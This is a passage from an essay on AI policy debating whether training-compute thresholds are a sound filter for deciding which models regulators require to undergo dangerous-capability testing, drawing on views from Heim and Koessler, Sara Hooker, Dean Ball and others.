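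A law would need a separate measure to track exposure. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses the number of users, requiring online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. They would not use the number of users as the initial filter, because a developer learns it only after release, when a dangerous model may already have spread.

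### The case for a filter and the replies to it

Heim and Koessler agree with critics that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they defend it because better measures come too late or cost too much to apply to every model. They also think compute is harder to manipulate than a test score, since a developer might change the result of one benchmark without changing the model much.

Transformer's essay adds that getting rid of the threshold would hurt small companies. Without one, a law that relies on dangerous-capability tests would have to require them for every new model, which large developers can afford but start-ups often can't.

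How strong this argument is depends on what share of dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and five are dangerous. If four of the five are above it, testing 20 models finds four, and finding the last one would take up to 980 more tests. If only two are above it, testing the same 20 misses three. Nobody has measured this share for real models, and a regulator that tests only above the threshold won't learn it, just as REACH produces little cancer data on substances made in small amounts. If three dangerous models were below the threshold, testing 50 of the 980 smaller models at random would find at least one of them only about 15% of the time, so the regulator would have to choose models that already show signs of unusual ability.

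Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. She said lawmakers who pick a compute threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited role of a threshold used as a filter. They expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually, so regulators would have time to adjust.

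Events so far support Hooker on the speed of change. About a year after Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore compute spent after pre-training, reinforcement learning made up about half of the total compute for xAI's Grok 4. A legislature needs about a year to pass an ordinary amendment and bring it into force. But Heim and Koessler's reply about compute as a filter still holds in part, because a weaker proxy can still separate a few dozen models from thousands of others.

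Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, sees compute thresholds as an example of a habit that the political scientist James C. Scott described in *Seeing Like a State*, in which governments impose simple measures on a complicated world so that they can administer it, as revolutionary France did when it replaced local units with the kilogram. Ball argues that if lawmakers raise a compute threshold as the frontier advances, it will cover only the largest companies, which he says already test their models seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged, he argues, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

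The Transformer essay accepts a rising threshold because the aim is to notice a new danger when it first appears, which will probably be in one of the largest models. It doesn't address what to do once smaller models pose the same danger. The argument answers Ball only if society uses the warning to prepare. Mandatory testing also gives the regulator results that a company testing voluntarily could keep to itself.

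Ball also mentions the Japanese company Sakana AI, which merged existing open-source models into a better one with very little new compute. The EU's rule for merged models covers this case if the company doing the merging can find out how much compute was used to train the original models.

The two sides disagree less than their essays' titles suggest. Ball would allow reporting requirements at the frontier to give policymakers "some peace of mind", and Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Ball would put more effort into voluntary technical standards and guidance for testing models, and into applying existing law. But someone would still need a filter to decide which models to test against those standards.

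Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number. Some versions of SB 1047 offered a transitional answer by covering both models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities. The essay in Transformer calls this wording "a bit of a fudge". The wording would have covered a model like R1 if its abilities matched those of much larger models. But a small developer may have to run capability tests to find out whether the law applies to its model, and the compute threshold was meant to spare it that work.
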